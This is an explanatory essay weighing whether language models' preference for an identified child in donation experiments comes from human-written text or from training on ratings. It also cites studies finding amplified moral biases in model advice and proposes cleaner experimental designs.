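The two models are much closer in dollars. The base model gave 86 cents more to the child and the instruction-trained version gave 99 cents more. Most of the increase in *d* comes from the instruction-trained model's answers varying less. The $5 limit may have hidden a larger increase, since that model always gave the child the maximum, but it's impossible to tell from the data. The only other pair, two versions of LLaMA 3 8B, doesn't help answer this because the base version produced few usable answers and the other always donated $5.

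Raiyan also points out that GPT-OSS-120B shows a much larger effect than GPT-OSS-20B. But those models differ in size, so comparing them reveals little about training on ratings. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which also had extensive training after learning to predict text, did not favor the child overall.

Somewhat better evidence suggests that at least part of the pattern comes from human text. LLaMA 3 70B Base, which had no training on ratings, favored the child. Marks and Vollberg report a preliminary finding that another base model, LLaMA 3.1 405B, rated amounts of money with an exponent of about 0.07, as flat as many of the models with further training. Mazeika and colleagues found that models from different developers have more similar preferences as they get larger, and suggest that this is because the models learn from much of the same text.

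Models could have learned from the way people write about victims in that text, or from its accounts of the experiments themselves. Raiyan's first seven experiments borrowed much of their wording from a famous paper, and all but the first told models that they were participants in a behavioral economics study who should answer "as a person would". A model that recognized the setup might have given the published result. This would explain why models favor Rokia when people in the large replications don't, but not why the models failed to reproduce other well-known results, such as the singularity effect or the smaller gifts to Rokia after the lesson.

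Some biases in models don't seem to come from human judgments. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models' answers to moral dilemmas with people's. The first study, as described in the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, used 22 realistic dilemmas and 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, and more inclined to favor inaction over action.

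In a second study, most of the models also tended to answer "no", so rewording the question could change their advice even though the action stayed the same. Cheung and colleagues report that people didn't show this tendency. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* adds that models preferred inaction even in more naturalistic cases where people did not. Neither bias concerns the number or identity of victims, but both are reasons not to assume that a model's behavior in an experiment reflects how people behave.

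To separate these explanations, researchers could write new appeals that don't resemble any published experiment and are equally clear about what a gift would achieve. They could test the same model after each stage of training, with enough money to avoid the ceiling and many different stories instead of many repeats of a few. If the preference for an identified child appeared in the base model and stayed the same size in dollars, human text would be the likely source. If it appeared or grew only after training on ratings, Raiyan's explanation would be more convincing. No later study has repeated the donation experiments on models released since April 2026, so it's unclear whether newer models show the same pattern.
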